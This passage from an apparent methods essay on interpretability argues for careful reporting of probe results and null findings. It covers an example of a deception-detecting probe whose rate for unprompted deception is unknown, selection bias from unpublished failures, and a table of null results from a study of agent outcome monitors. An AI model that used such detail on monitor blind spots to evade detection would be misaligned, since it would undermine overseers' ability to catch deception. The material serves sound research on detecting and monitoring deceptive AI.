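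An auditor could report a single probe's result with the same care, as in this example with invented figures: "The probe flagged none of 10,000 transcripts. It detects 92% of prompted lies, but its detection rate for unprompted deception is unknown."

### Publishing failures

If researchers publish only successes, readers cannot tell how many attempts each one took. Suppose ten groups look for a property that a network does not encode, each with a 5% false-positive rate. There is a 40% chance that at least one appears to find it, and readers would not see the failures. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) calls such omissions "selection bias by silence" and devotes an appendix to four cases in which its own procedure did not work cleanly.

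A published failure can also lead to a discovery. The linear probe's failure on Othello-GPT became useful because the original researchers reported it alongside a nonlinear probe's success, which gave others a specific puzzle and a network to study it on.

One practical reason researchers have not to publish failures is the work involved. Ferreira and colleagues say that training the probes is usually the most demanding stage, since every choice multiplies their number. Their software automates much of the work, including the random-label controls. A researcher can also reduce the work by making a narrower claim. For example, reporting only that "this probe failed" requires no search over layers. Even the planted signals in the specimen would require only 1,400 linear probes (two strengths, 100 runs and seven penalties) on activations that the researcher has already stored.

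Reporting a null result in detail need not take much space. *Outcome Monitors* (2026), a study of AI agents whose tools fail without an error message, reports six null results in a six-row table. Each row gives the number of paired cases, the observed difference and the smallest effect that the study had an 80% chance of detecting. The observed differences were all under 3 percentage points, but the smallest detectable effects were between 17 and 23 points. Readers can therefore see that all six tests could easily have missed a 10-point effect, which they couldn't have learned from "no significant difference" alone.

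Someone can always propose another probe, which is a fair objection to a claim of strict absence. But an untried probe does not contradict a claim that names the probes, the places and the smallest detectable signal. Some untried probes would also add nothing to the earlier ones. *What Lies Beyond Perception* proves that adding a monitor to a group increases what the group can distinguish only if the new monitor separates two inputs that all the others merge. We can therefore ask a critic what the proposed probe would use that the earlier ones discarded, such as a product of two features or a token that nobody examined. If there is a good answer, the probe belongs in the report's list of untested alternatives and is probably the next experiment to run.
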